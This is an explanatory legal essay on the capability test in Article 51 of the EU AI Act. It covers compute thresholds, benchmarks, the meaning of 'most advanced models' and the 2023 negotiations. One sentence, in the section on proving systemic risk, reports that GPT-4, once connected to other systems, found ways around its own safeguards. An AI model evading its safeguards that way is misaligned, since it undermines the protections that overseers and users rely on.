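# High-impact capabilities assessed by evaluation: the capability test in Article 51 of the EU AI Act

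## How does the AI Act decide that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk?

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of its articles concern AI systems, which are finished products such as software that ranks job applicants. Chapter V concerns general-purpose AI models, the large models that many such products run on, including OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models. As European Parliament Research notes in *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

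Chapter V has two tiers of duties. Companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market must, with some exemptions for open-source models, document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk" have further duties, and Article 51 sets out which models belong in this upper tier. The central condition is that the model has "high-impact capabilities". The Act doesn't prescribe a specific test for these capabilities, but it presumes that a model has them if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, unless its provider can show otherwise.

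### The definitions

Article 3, points 63 to 65, defines the key terms. These 2024 definitions still apply, as does Article 51, although the European Parliament and Council amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), mostly to postpone and simplify the rules for high-risk AI systems. In Article 3, the amendment reworded only the definition of "safety component" and added two definitions for small and mid-sized companies. In Chapter V, which contains Article 51, it replaced only one paragraph, on codes of practice.

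Article 3 of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications. Such models are typically trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision, in which the model learns by predicting parts of the data and needs no human labels, but the definition does not require this. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

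The Act's definition of a general-purpose model contains no numerical threshold, so a company may be unsure whether its model is general enough. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rule of thumb that a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The model's actual abilities override this rule. A model that took 10^24 operations to train but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, while a model below the threshold is if it proves competent across many tasks.

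Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the ...". Because this definition compares a model with others, the threshold rises as the best models improve. How close a model must come to the best is open to dispute.

Point 65 defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that other companies build on it.

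The third definition depends on the second. A mediocre model with very many users could do a lot of damage in Europe, but the damage would not fit the definition in point 65 unless it was specific to capabilities at the level of the most advanced models. The classification therefore starts from what a model can do, and nobody has to show first that it has caused harm.

### Training compute, benchmarks and evaluations

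A language model consists largely of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. The training program compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve later predictions. Computers do all of this through arithmetic. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of these operations used in training, not the number performed per second.

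For many language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Producing a guess takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. The European Commission accepts the formula for large "dense" language models, which use every parameter to process every token.

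Take an invented model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) and 15 trillion training tokens (1.5 × 10^13):

6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

This model falls just short of Article 51's threshold of 10^25 operations. Trained on 20 trillion tokens, it would exceed the threshold, at 1.2 × 10^25. A model a tenth of the size would need about 167 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. The Commission's guidelines also allow an estimate from the hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. In a worked example for Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, the Commission assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation. At that rate, 10,000 chips would take a little over three weeks to perform 10^25 operations, and a single chip would take about 640 years.

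Applying the formula requires deciding which operations count as training. The preamble to the Act mentions pre-training (the long first run on general data), fine-tuning (later training on narrower material) and the generation of synthetic data. Under the European Commission's more detailed guidance, a company that has a model write 100 practice texts, keeps the best 10 for training and publishes none of them must count the computation for all 100. If it passes the abilities of a "parent" model on to a smaller one, a technique known as distillation, it need not count the computation that trained the parent. Estimates need only be accurate to within 30%, in the provider's best judgement. An honest estimate of 9 × 10^24 for the invented model above is therefore compatible with a true figure anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, a range that includes the threshold.

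A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so that different models can be compared on the same test. If a model solves 870 of a benchmark's 1,000 mathematics problems, it scores 87%, which can be compared with another model's 91%. The score measures performance on these problems under these conditions. Inferring much from it about mathematical ability in general, let alone capability in general, requires further argument.

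Evaluation is a broader term than benchmarking and covers any systematic attempt to find out what a model can do or how it behaves. Evaluators can run benchmarks, have specialists probe a model for dangerous knowledge, have testers try to get around its safeguards, or compare how well people perform a task with and without its help. Training compute, by contrast, measures the computation used to train a model. A company can estimate it from its plans before the first training run, but it can't run an evaluation until there is a model to test.

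### Article 51 in order

Article 51 has three paragraphs in the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026. The first sets out two conditions, and meeting either is enough for a general-purpose model to be classified as posing systemic risk.

Point (a) is the capability test. A model meets it if it has high-impact capabilities when assessed with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including indicators and benchmarks. The provision does not name any benchmarks, set a score, identify the "most advanced" models for the comparison, or assign the testing to anyone.

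Under point (b), the Commission may designate a model by deciding that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those in point (a), taking into account the criteria in Annex XIII. It may do this on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. Because point (b) covers impact as well as capabilities, factors such as the number of users carry some weight.

Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities "pursuant to paragraph 1, point (a)" if the cumulative computation used for its training exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. Compute is therefore evidence for the capability condition, not a third condition alongside capability and designation. The presumption lets an authority infer high-impact capabilities from the amount of training compute until someone rebuts the inference.

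Two hypothetical cases show the difference this makes. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^25 operations on a training run that goes badly and produces a model well behind the leaders. The model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities but lacks them, and the provider may argue this to the Commission. Now suppose another company uses 5 × 10^24 operations, half the threshold, and its model equals the best in the world on every test that anyone runs. The presumption doesn't apply, but the model has high-impact capabilities on the plain words of Article 3(64), so it meets point (a). If compute were a separate criterion, the first company would have nothing to argue, and the second model could enter the upper tier only by designation.

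In practice, the distinction between capabilities and training compute tends to fade. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines explains the two routes by which a model can be classified as posing systemic risk, and it labels the capability route "Compute threshold condition". That label is wrong as a description of Article 51(1)(a), since the FAQ entry itself goes on to define the condition by capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. But it reasonably describes how a company finds out where it stands, because a provider can calculate its training compute with a formula, while nobody has told it which tests would establish whether its model has those capabilities.

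Paragraph 3 lets the Commission fill the gap through delegated acts, which are binding measures that adjust or supplement parts of a law. The Commission can use them to amend the thresholds and "to supplement benchmarks and indicators" when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The drafting is slightly odd, because it mentions thresholds in paragraphs 1 and 2 although only paragraph 2 has a number, and it mentions existing benchmarks although the article lists none. The 2026 amendment kept this power. The power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

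Recital 111 explains the reasoning behind Article 51. Recitals form the preamble of an EU law and help readers interpret its articles, but cannot override them. The premise of Recital 111 is that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". It describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", based on the state of the art when the Act entered into force. The compute figure is an "initial threshold", which the European Commission should adjust over time and supplement with benchmarks and indicators. These tools should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk. The recital also notes that the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer only after release.

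Under the recital, a model that crosses the compute threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, whereas Article 51(2) presumes only that it has high-impact capabilities. Its classification as a model with systemic risk then follows from Article 51(1). The article prevails, so compute serves as evidence of capability.

### What classification brings, and who acts

Article 55, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the extra duties. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

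Evaluation serves two purposes in the Act. Under Article 51, it would establish whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk tier, while Article 55 requires companies whose models are already in that tier to evaluate them in order to find and reduce risks. The law therefore requires the most demanding tests only after a model has been classified as posing systemic risk.

The process starts with the provider, which is the company or other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The provider estimates the model's training compute and has two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that the model has crossed or will cross the threshold. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market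 before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises these companies. Article 3 treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission, so the two are legally the same body. National authorities cannot enforce Chapter V. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information at the end of that month, some of them about model safety, security and independent external evaluations.

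The scientific panel is a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. It has been at work since at least November 2026, when *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) listed Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as its chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. The panel can send the Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning that a model may belong in the systemic-risk tier, but only the Commission can designate the model.

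## What does it mean to match or exceed the most advanced models?

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities by comparing a model with "the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The Act doesn't specify which models those are, which abilities to compare or how close a model must come. The European Commission gave its interpretation in its guidelines of July 2025. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

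### Which models are the most advanced?

"The most advanced models" could refer to the best current model, to a group of leading models, or to the models that led when legislators agreed on the wording in 2023.

If "the most advanced models" means the single best model, the standard changes whenever a new model takes the lead. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, publishes a capabilities index that combines benchmark results into one score per model. Two OpenAI models have had the longest leads on this index: GPT-4, for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and o1, for a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times from February 2024 through June 2026, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

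Such short leads fit badly with the Act's deadlines. A provider has up to two weeks to notify the Commission, by which time the typical leader would have about five weeks left in the class. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider whose model the Commission has designated must wait at least six months to request a reassessment. That is nearly twice the longest lead any model since GPT-4 has held on the index. The legislators therefore probably did not have a single, constantly changing leader in mind.

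The order at the top also depends on tiny differences. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was first on the index with 161 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro second with 160. A later table from Epoch AI has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead, by 161.3 to 161.0. The confidence interval around each score is more than eleven points wide, so nobody can tell from these numbers which model is better, yet applying a single-leader rule would still require choosing one.

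Article 3(64) refers to "models" in the plural, which suggests a comparison with a group. The European Commission reads it this way and asks whether a model is "amongst the most advanced models at the time of notification". *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an early legal commentary on the political deal of December 2023, took the definition to cover roughly the then-current "frontier" models, which are the focus of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies.

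One way to decide how many models belong in the group is to include every model whose score overlaps with the leader's once measurement error is taken into account. In Epoch AI's table, at least 18 other models have confidence intervals that overlap with that of GPT-5.5 Pro. One of them is Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which scores 144.2, about 17 points lower, and is included only because its score is so uncertain that its interval reaches 159.8. Comparing intervals is a crude method, and better statistics might shorten the list, but with any tolerance based on measurement error, the less precisely a model has been measured, the more easily it "matches" the best. A fixed margin in points would avoid this problem, but Article 3(64) doesn't provide one.

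The remaining possibility is that the definition refers permanently to the frontier of 2023. This would give companies a stable threshold, but one that is now very low. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, used OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as an illustrative reference. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129.3 on Epoch AI's index, while GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2025 flagship, scores 140.9. A threshold set at the level of GPT-4o, let alone the models of 2023, would therefore include small, cheap models that are not considered advanced today.

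In the European Commission's view, the definition of high-impact capabilities does not refer to "a fixed level of capabilities", and the level should change "as capabilities increase and risks evolve". Article 51(3) supports this view because it requires the Commission to keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art. Someone must still choose the reference model, and Hobbhahn and colleagues would leave that choice to the enforcement authority, based on "legal, policy and risk considerations". They are right that testing can't settle it. A test can measure how far a model is behind the leader, but deciding how large a gap still counts as a match means deciding whom to regulate.

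### Can a model leave the class?

If the standard moves, new releases can push older models out of the class even though the older models' risks and uses have not changed. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) call this the "moving target problem" in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. They add that the definition becomes fuzzy during a plateau, when many models reach similar levels and none stands out as most advanced.

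It is unclear whether a model loses its systemic-risk classification once newer models overtake it. Article 51(1) uses the present tense (a model that "has" high-impact capabilities), which suggests that the classification lapses when the model no longer has them. But the Act has no procedure for this. A provider can contest the classification when it notifies the European Commission, which then looks at the most advanced models at that time. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment later. Neither option suits a model that was at the frontier when its provider notified the Commission but has since been overtaken. Such a model's training compute also does not change, so the presumption in Article 51(2) continues to apply.

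Figures from Epoch AI show how far the relative standard and the compute figure can diverge:

| Model | Release | Index score | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.8 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 149.7 | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.3 | no estimate |

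Claude 3.7 Sonnet, once Anthropic's flagship, is over the compute threshold, so the Act presumes that it has high-impact capabilities. But it is now almost 20 points behind the leader, and it no longer has such capabilities on any reading that compares it with the current best models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro performs about as well as GPT-5 with an estimated seventh of the compute, which puts it just under the threshold. It would have been among the best models in the world in August 2025, but it came out in April 2026, a day after GPT-5.5 Pro, and is about 12 points behind. The Act doesn't specify how close a model must be to the best ones to match them, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro qualifies.

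A relative standard keeps the class small if the margin is narrow, whereas a fixed compute threshold lets it grow every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates how much computing power will be available for AI and divides the training share among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. It projects that the number of models above any fixed threshold will grow at an accelerating rate, with between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028 (90% confidence). A threshold ten times higher would still cover between 45 and 148. The median estimates are probably too low, because the underlying database includes only notable models.

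A commentary on artificialintelligenceact.eu urges the Commission to update the compute threshold, arguing that it suited the handful of models above it when the Act passed but may soon fail to single out the most advanced ones. The commentary also calls for a fast, reliable way for providers to contest the presumption. Hobbhahn and colleagues would reset the capability threshold every six months. Either change would bring the class closer to the definition but make it somewhat less predictable. A company can plan a training run around a fixed compute threshold, but under a relative standard, a rival's release a week before launch could decide whether the company's model belongs to the class.

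### All capabilities, or only one?

The definition uses the plural "capabilities" without specifying how many of them have to match. For example, three leading models might be tested on two benchmarks, with model A scoring 90 in mathematics and 70 in coding, model B scoring 70 and 90, and model C scoring 80 on both. If a model must match the best result in every domain, none of the three qualifies. If one domain is enough, A and B qualify but C does not. If the average counts, all three tie at 80 when the domains are weighted equally, but when mathematics counts double, A leads with 83, followed by C with 80 and B with 77.

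The every-domain reading can't be right, since it could mean that no model qualifies. Of the other two, recital 111 supports the overall reading, because the legislators wanted tools that predict a model's "generality" as well as its capabilities. Hobbhahn and colleagues also use a measure of general capability, and they warn that mathematical benchmarks alone would miss much of what a model can do.

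One reason to let a single domain count as well is that Article 3(65) covers serious harm to public health or public security, which a model could cause through skill in biology or hacking while being mediocre at everything else. Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designation, also gives this view some support. As reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, one criterion groups a model's input and output modalities, such as text to text or text to image, with the state-of-the-art thresholds for determining high-impact capabilities. That suggests comparing image generators with other image generators rather than with the best chatbot.

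*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) applies this reasoning to ESM3, a protein-design model trained with less compute than the threshold. It argues that ESM3 could help someone with certain stages of creating a biological threat, and that the Commission could designate it on that basis. The argument relies on point (b) of Article 51(1), where the wording "capabilities or an impact equivalent" is more flexible than that of point (a). It also requires ESM3 to count as a general-purpose model, which is far from obvious because ESM3 specializes in proteins.

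If matching or exceeding the most advanced models in a single domain were enough under point (a), the rule would need some limit. Without one, an otherwise average general-purpose model that was the world's best at translating Estonian contracts would be classified as having systemic risk. Counting only domains in which a model could do large-scale harm would be sensible, but Article 3(64) contains no such restriction.

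### "Recorded" and "evaluated"

The word "recorded" applies only to the capabilities of the most advanced models, which someone must have documented, presumably by testing. The model being assessed needs only to have the relevant capabilities. An ability in a leading model doesn't raise the standard until someone documents it, so the standard can rise without any new release as users discover what existing models can do. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research or development before release, so a laboratory's unreleased prototype shouldn't set the standard.

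The definition doesn't require the record to be independent, so a score that a company publishes about its own model might be enough. The European Commission also lets a provider that contests the presumption submit forecasts of benchmark results if it hasn't finished training the model being assessed. The comparison can then be between a prediction about that model and a measurement of another.

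Article 51(1)(a) does not specify who evaluates a model, but the notification procedure suggests that providers evaluate their models first, because a notification must include information showing that the model meets the condition. The Commission then makes the final decision, subject to review by the courts.

Under recital 111, "appropriate" tools should be "strong predictors", which is a demanding standard. A difficult mathematics benchmark could separate the top models very well and still be a poor predictor of their generality or systemic risk. The European Commission expects to specify the tools in delegated acts, and commentators have meanwhile used different standards. *First Analysis of the EU Artifical Intelligence Act* (2024), a French legal study, treats the criteria in Annex XIII as the measure of high-impact capabilities. But Article 51 attaches that annex to designation under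 point (b), and several of the criteria, including the number of parameters and the size of the training data, aren't test results.

*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reads the power to adopt benchmarks as a power to create further presumptions. On that view, a model that reached a set benchmark score would, like one that reached the compute threshold, be presumed to have high-impact capabilities unless its provider showed otherwise. This reading fits the Commission's guidelines, which leave room for new "requirements" that trigger the presumption. It would also make imperfect tests less of a problem, since a provider could still challenge the conclusion drawn from its model's score.

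### Is capability enough without proof of systemic risk?

Hacker and colleagues argue that Article 51(1) covers a model with high-impact capabilities only if the model also poses systemic risk as defined in Article 3(65). That definition requires more than capability. If capability were enough, every one of the most advanced models would be classified as having systemic risk, even one with near-perfect guardrails that posed none. They concede that the words "any of the following conditions" in Article 51(1) seem at first to make capability sufficient.

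Under Article 51(1), a model "shall" be classified as having systemic risk if it meets any one condition, and point (a) mentions only capabilities. Recital 111, which the European Commission reproduces on its website, likewise says that a model with high-impact capabilities should count as presenting systemic risks. The Commission's guidelines follow the same logic. Under them, mitigations such as guardrails, whether planned or already in place, are no ground for removing a model from the class, because the risk that the mitigations address still exists and the provider must go on assessing it.

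Article 52(2) gives their argument more support. It lets a provider argue that "exceptionally", although its model meets the capability condition, the model presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. This provision would have no purpose if capability alone decided the classification. But it applies to a model that already meets the condition, and the provider must show that the risk is absent. If systemic risk were part of the condition, the Commission would have to establish it. Under Article 52(3), the Commission need only find the provider's arguments insufficient. The Commission also says that the provider's duties continue while it considers those arguments. The better reading is that a model is classified by its capability and that the absence of systemic risk is a defence.

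The difference matters because systemic risk would be hard to prove. Hacker and colleagues discuss when a risk is "specific" to high-impact capabilities. If the word refers to whole categories of risk, such as help with cyberattacks or disinformation, few would qualify, since older models pose them too. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a broad reading that covers any risk arising from abilities that the most advanced models have, even if other models share those abilities. But they conclude that the Act requires the risk to be significantly higher in the most advanced models than in lesser ones. To prove that, an authority would have to assess the same risk in both groups and show that it is markedly higher in the most advanced models.

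*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* found this difficult when it reviewed the risks that OpenAI had listed for GPT-4. Most had already appeared in smaller predecessors. The one newly observed risk came from connecting the model to other systems, which let it find ways around its own safeguards. The commentary calls the definitions of high-impact capabilities and systemic risk "tautologically structured" and expects providers to use their right of rebuttal often.

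It is hard to see which rebuttals would succeed for a model that really is at the frontier. The Commission's guidelines exclude mitigations and give no example of a highly capable model without systemic risk. A company could perhaps point to very limited distribution, such as supplying the model only to three hospitals for use on offline computers, but the Commission might consider that a mitigation too.

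Lawyers' summaries of the Act differ on the same point, though they cover it only briefly. DLA Piper's blog Technology's Legal Edge says that a model poses systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it. The law firm Paul, Weiss instead starts from the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), an approach closer to that of Hacker and colleagues.

### Does the test bind a provider below the compute threshold?

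The company in the earlier example trained a model equal to the best in the world using 5 × 10^24 operations, half the threshold, so the presumption doesn't apply. The Commission hasn't designated the model either. Does the company have to do anything?

Under the Act's wording, a model can meet the capability condition in Article 51(1), point (a), without a prior decision by the Commission, which point (b) does require. Article 52(1) requires a provider to notify the Commission when its model "meets the condition referred to in Article 51(1), point (a)", and doesn't mention the compute figure in Article 51(2). The European Commission's summary above the article also tells providers to notify if their model meets "the compute threshold or high-impact capabilities", though the page warns that its summaries aren't binding.

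The European Commission takes a narrower view in its guidelines, which tie the duty to notify to requirements that trigger the presumption of high-impact capabilities. Two footnotes add that the only such requirements, until a delegated act creates others, are compute thresholds: one of 10^25 operations, and a separate one for companies that modify another provider's high-impact model. On this view, our company does not have to notify anyone. The Commission's FAQ also presents designation as the route for models below the threshold.

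Yet under the same guidelines, a provider must comply with "the relevant obligations" as soon as its model meets either condition in Article 51(1). The company would then not have to notify the Commission about its model, but would still have to evaluate it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

Point (a) seems to apply even before the Commission has approved any tools for testing models. Article 51(3) empowers the Commission only to "supplement" benchmarks and indicators, and nothing in it suspends point (a) until the Commission does so. If it did, the Commission could disable the capability test by never adopting a delegated act. The argument against this reading is that point (a) covers capabilities "evaluated on the basis of appropriate technical tools", so perhaps no model meets it until someone has tested the model with tools that the Commission has approved. The prospect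 of fines strengthens that argument, because a company should be able to tell from the law when it is breaking it.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats compute as only one of several ways a model can be classified as having systemic risk, but the most concrete, and so probably the most relevant in the near term. The footnotes in the guidelines would give our company a good defence against a fine for failing to notify. They would help less if the AI Office asked why the company had done no risk assessment for a model it advertised as equal to the best in the world.

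## How did a test of capabilities enter the 2023 negotiations?

That company's uncertain position goes back to the autumn of 2023, when negotiators made capability the legal condition and treated training compute as evidence of it. They wrote the condition in a little over two months during the trilogue, the closed talks in which the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle the text of an EU law. Spain held the rotating presidency of the Council, which represents the member states' governments, so Spanish officials negotiated on their behalf and circulated compromise texts among them.

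None of the three institutions entered the talks with a capability test. The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI systems by their use, and the Council had added rules for general-purpose systems in high-risk areas. Parliament had introduced the term "foundation model", close to what the Act now calls a general-purpose AI model. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) notes that Parliament wanted obligations for all of these models, regardless of their risk category. Some governments found that too broad. According to a Parliament official quoted by TIME, the Commission then proposed two tiers as a compromise, so someone had to decide which models belonged in the upper tier.

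### October: "very capable" models

The Commission made this suggestion orally at the trilogue of 2 and 3 October. The most detailed account, Open Future's *Commission proposes a "two tier compromise solution" for foundation models* (2023), quotes a newsletter that quotes the news service Contexte, which relied on unnamed sources. In this account, all foundation models would follow good practices such as documentation and testing, and those "with significant impact" would face extra duties such as evaluation or third-party audits. One source said that the threshold was "not yet clear", and another that "size could be a criterion". TIME's report supports the claim that the idea came from the Commission, but the details come only from Contexte's sources. Open Future's account mentions evaluation only as a duty for models already in the upper tier.

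On 17 October the presidency put a fuller version in writing for the member states' ambassadors, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), document 13921/23. An annex described possible compromises, still "without concrete drafting proposals". The upper tier would consist of "very capable foundation models", whose capabilities would "go beyond the current state-of-the-art" and might not yet be fully understood. Their providers would have to assess and reduce risks, allow outside testing, and undergo regular compliance checks.

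The presidency admitted that it had no direct way to identify such models, because there were "not yet tools and methodologies to predict and measure the capabilities of those models". Researchers had therefore turned to proxies such as training compute. The paper gives no figure for the compute threshold, only the target of matching the amount expected for the best models of 2024 and 2025. The plan treated compute as a temporary measure. The Commission would later use implementing acts, which are binding measures it adopts under the member states' supervision, to specify "the concrete tools and methodologies" for measuring capabilities. It would then adjust the threshold on the basis of those tools.

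This paper already contains much of the present procedure. A model above the threshold would be presumed very capable, and its provider would have to notify the new AI Office. The provider could rebut the presumption by showing that the model "should not be considered very capable, despite reaching the threshold". In exceptional cases, the Office could also place a model that fell below the threshold in the upper tier, for instance after a warning from scientists.

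The presidency also proposed two other uses for benchmarks. Implementing acts would set benchmarks for deciding whether a model was competent at enough tasks to count as a foundation model, and every provider of a foundation model would have to evaluate it with standardised protocols before release. For the upper tier, the paper also mentions the amount of training data and the number of high-risk applications built on a model as possible measures. Popular systems would form a third group, with provisional thresholds of 10,000 registered business users or 45 million end users. The figure of 10,000 appeared in every later draft.

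### What companies and campaigners wanted

Google wanted no extra tier, but argued that if legislators insisted on one, they should base it on performance "assessed through output-evaluations, not compute, user number or training data". Its October position paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, compares this to crash-testing cars instead of inspecting how they are made. Of the autumn's proposals, Google's comes closest to the capability condition in Article 51(1)(a).

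Google conceded that benchmarks and evaluations were "still very nascent", and the presidency had made a similar concession. The presidency wanted to use compute until the tools were ready and then have the Commission write them into law. Google expected any tools written into law to go out of date almost at once, and wanted voluntary codes to determine which evaluations to use and which models they covered. Under Google's approach, companies would have had a large say in which of their own models the upper tier included.

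The paper also switches between capability and risk. In one argument against compute, it imagines two models trained with the same number of operations, only one of them with careful data governance and safety testing. That model is safer, so compute doesn't measure risk. That is true, but a capability test wouldn't separate the two models either if they were equally capable. Google acknowledges elsewhere in the paper that capability and risk are different. The legislators eventually chose to classify models by capability and to deal with safety measures through the duties that follow from classification.

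The European AI Forum, which represents AI companies in Europe, rejected the presidency's definition on 24 October, together with the German developer Aleph Alpha and the firms Lengoo and Nyonic. Their statement, *Regulation of Foundation Models/General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), denies any correlation between compute and capabilities beyond the fact that a model "may be 'large'". That goes too far, since even Google accepted that the two are correlated when the architecture, training algorithm and data stay the same. The statement also defines FLOPS as operations per second, whereas the presidency meant the total number of operations used in training.

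The Forum wanted to divide models by openness, not to replace compute with a capability test. A provider who published the model and its risk documentation would have no further obligations, while closed models would face external testing and audits. The Forum also credited the presidency with pointing out that "there is currently no widely accepted definition of very capable [foundation models]". However, the October paper's passage on very capable models does offer a definition. It concedes instead that there is no way to measure whether a model meets that definition, a problem that remains in the Act.

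Bas (2023), in *RCG Position Paper*, written for the catastrophic-risk organisation Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, took a position close to the presidency's. He proposed a class of "frontier models, initially defined by compute-based thresholds", and suggested starting at 10^24 operations, a level that only seven models then exceeded. Regulators would lower the threshold as better algorithms achieved the same abilities with less compute, and raise it as they came to understand existing models better. He also wanted compute thresholds to be "complemented with other benchmarks". The word "other" suggests that he regarded compute as a benchmark too, and so used "benchmark" for yardsticks in general as well as for sets of test questions. The same ambiguity appears in the Council's papers.

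### November: "high-impact" models become "high-impact capabilities"

After the trilogue of 24 October, an agreement on tiers seemed within reach, according to Taylor Wessing. By early November, when the presidency proposed rules for supervising the models, the upper tier had been renamed "high-impact" foundation models. Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) describes a proposal of 7 November that would require the Commission to use red teams, groups of testers who act as attackers, on these models. Akin's summary mentions neither benchmarks nor compute. Digital Watch's *EU Council’s Spanish presidency proposes governance framework for AI foundation models* adds that the plan included a scientific panel, and names GPT-4 as an example of the models concerned. In these accounts, supervisors again evaluate a model once it is already in the upper tier.

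France, Germany and Italy then opposed binding rules for foundation models, and on 19 November the Commission circulated a compromise. *EU AI Act update* (2023), from Technology's Legal Edge, reports that the compromise used the term "general-purpose AI models", which the Act still uses.

The phrase "high-impact capabilities" seems to combine two earlier ideas. The Commission's oral proposal concerned models with "significant impact", which suggests counting users or applications, while the October paper concerned very capable models. This is an inference from the wording, and no document gives the reason for the choice. It would explain why the name is slightly misleading, since under Article 3(64) a model can have high-impact capabilities without having had any impact.

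### 28 November: the test appears in the draft law

On 28 November 2023, the Council presidency sent the ambassadors a draft containing the capability test in almost its final wording (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023, document 16097/23). The draft's definition of high-impact capabilities, which includes the words "match or exceed", is essentially the one now in Article 3(64). Under the draft's Article A, a model poses systemic risk if it has such capabilities "evaluated on the basis of appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks".

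This standard is easier to meet than the one in the October paper. "Go beyond the current state-of-the-art" covers only models better than any that exist, while "match or exceed" also covers models that equal the best. The negotiators also made evaluation part of the classification rule, although the presidency had written six weeks earlier that the necessary tools did not exist, and the November document doesn't claim that anyone had developed them since.

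It is unclear who wrote these words. According to the covering note, officials prepared the proposal "at technical level" by merging elements of the Council's and Parliament's positions. But neither position, as the note describes it, contained anything like this test. The next version, from 6 December, marks its changes against "Commission compromise proposal v2", so the Commission probably supplied the underlying text.

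Article A contained a second condition, separate from capability. A model would pose systemic risk if it had "a significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". The draft presumed such an impact once a model had 10,000 registered business users in the EU. It listed the conditions without an "and" or an "or" between them, but it required providers to notify the Commission when their models met "points (a) or (b)", so either was presumably enough. On that reading, a mediocre model used in 12,000 companies' customer-service software would have entered the upper tier because of its reach.

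That result conflicted with the draft's definitions. They described a model with systemic risk as one with high-impact capabilities, whose outputs "may not be known and understood" when it is developed and released and which "may therefore raise systemic risks". The customer-service model would have met the classification rule without fitting this definition. In November the drafters also used "therefore" to present the risk as a consequence of the capabilities. In the dispute over whether a provider or an authority must deal with systemic risk separately, this supports the view that capability alone classifies a model. But the drafters later deleted the sentence, so it is weak evidence for the meaning of the final text.

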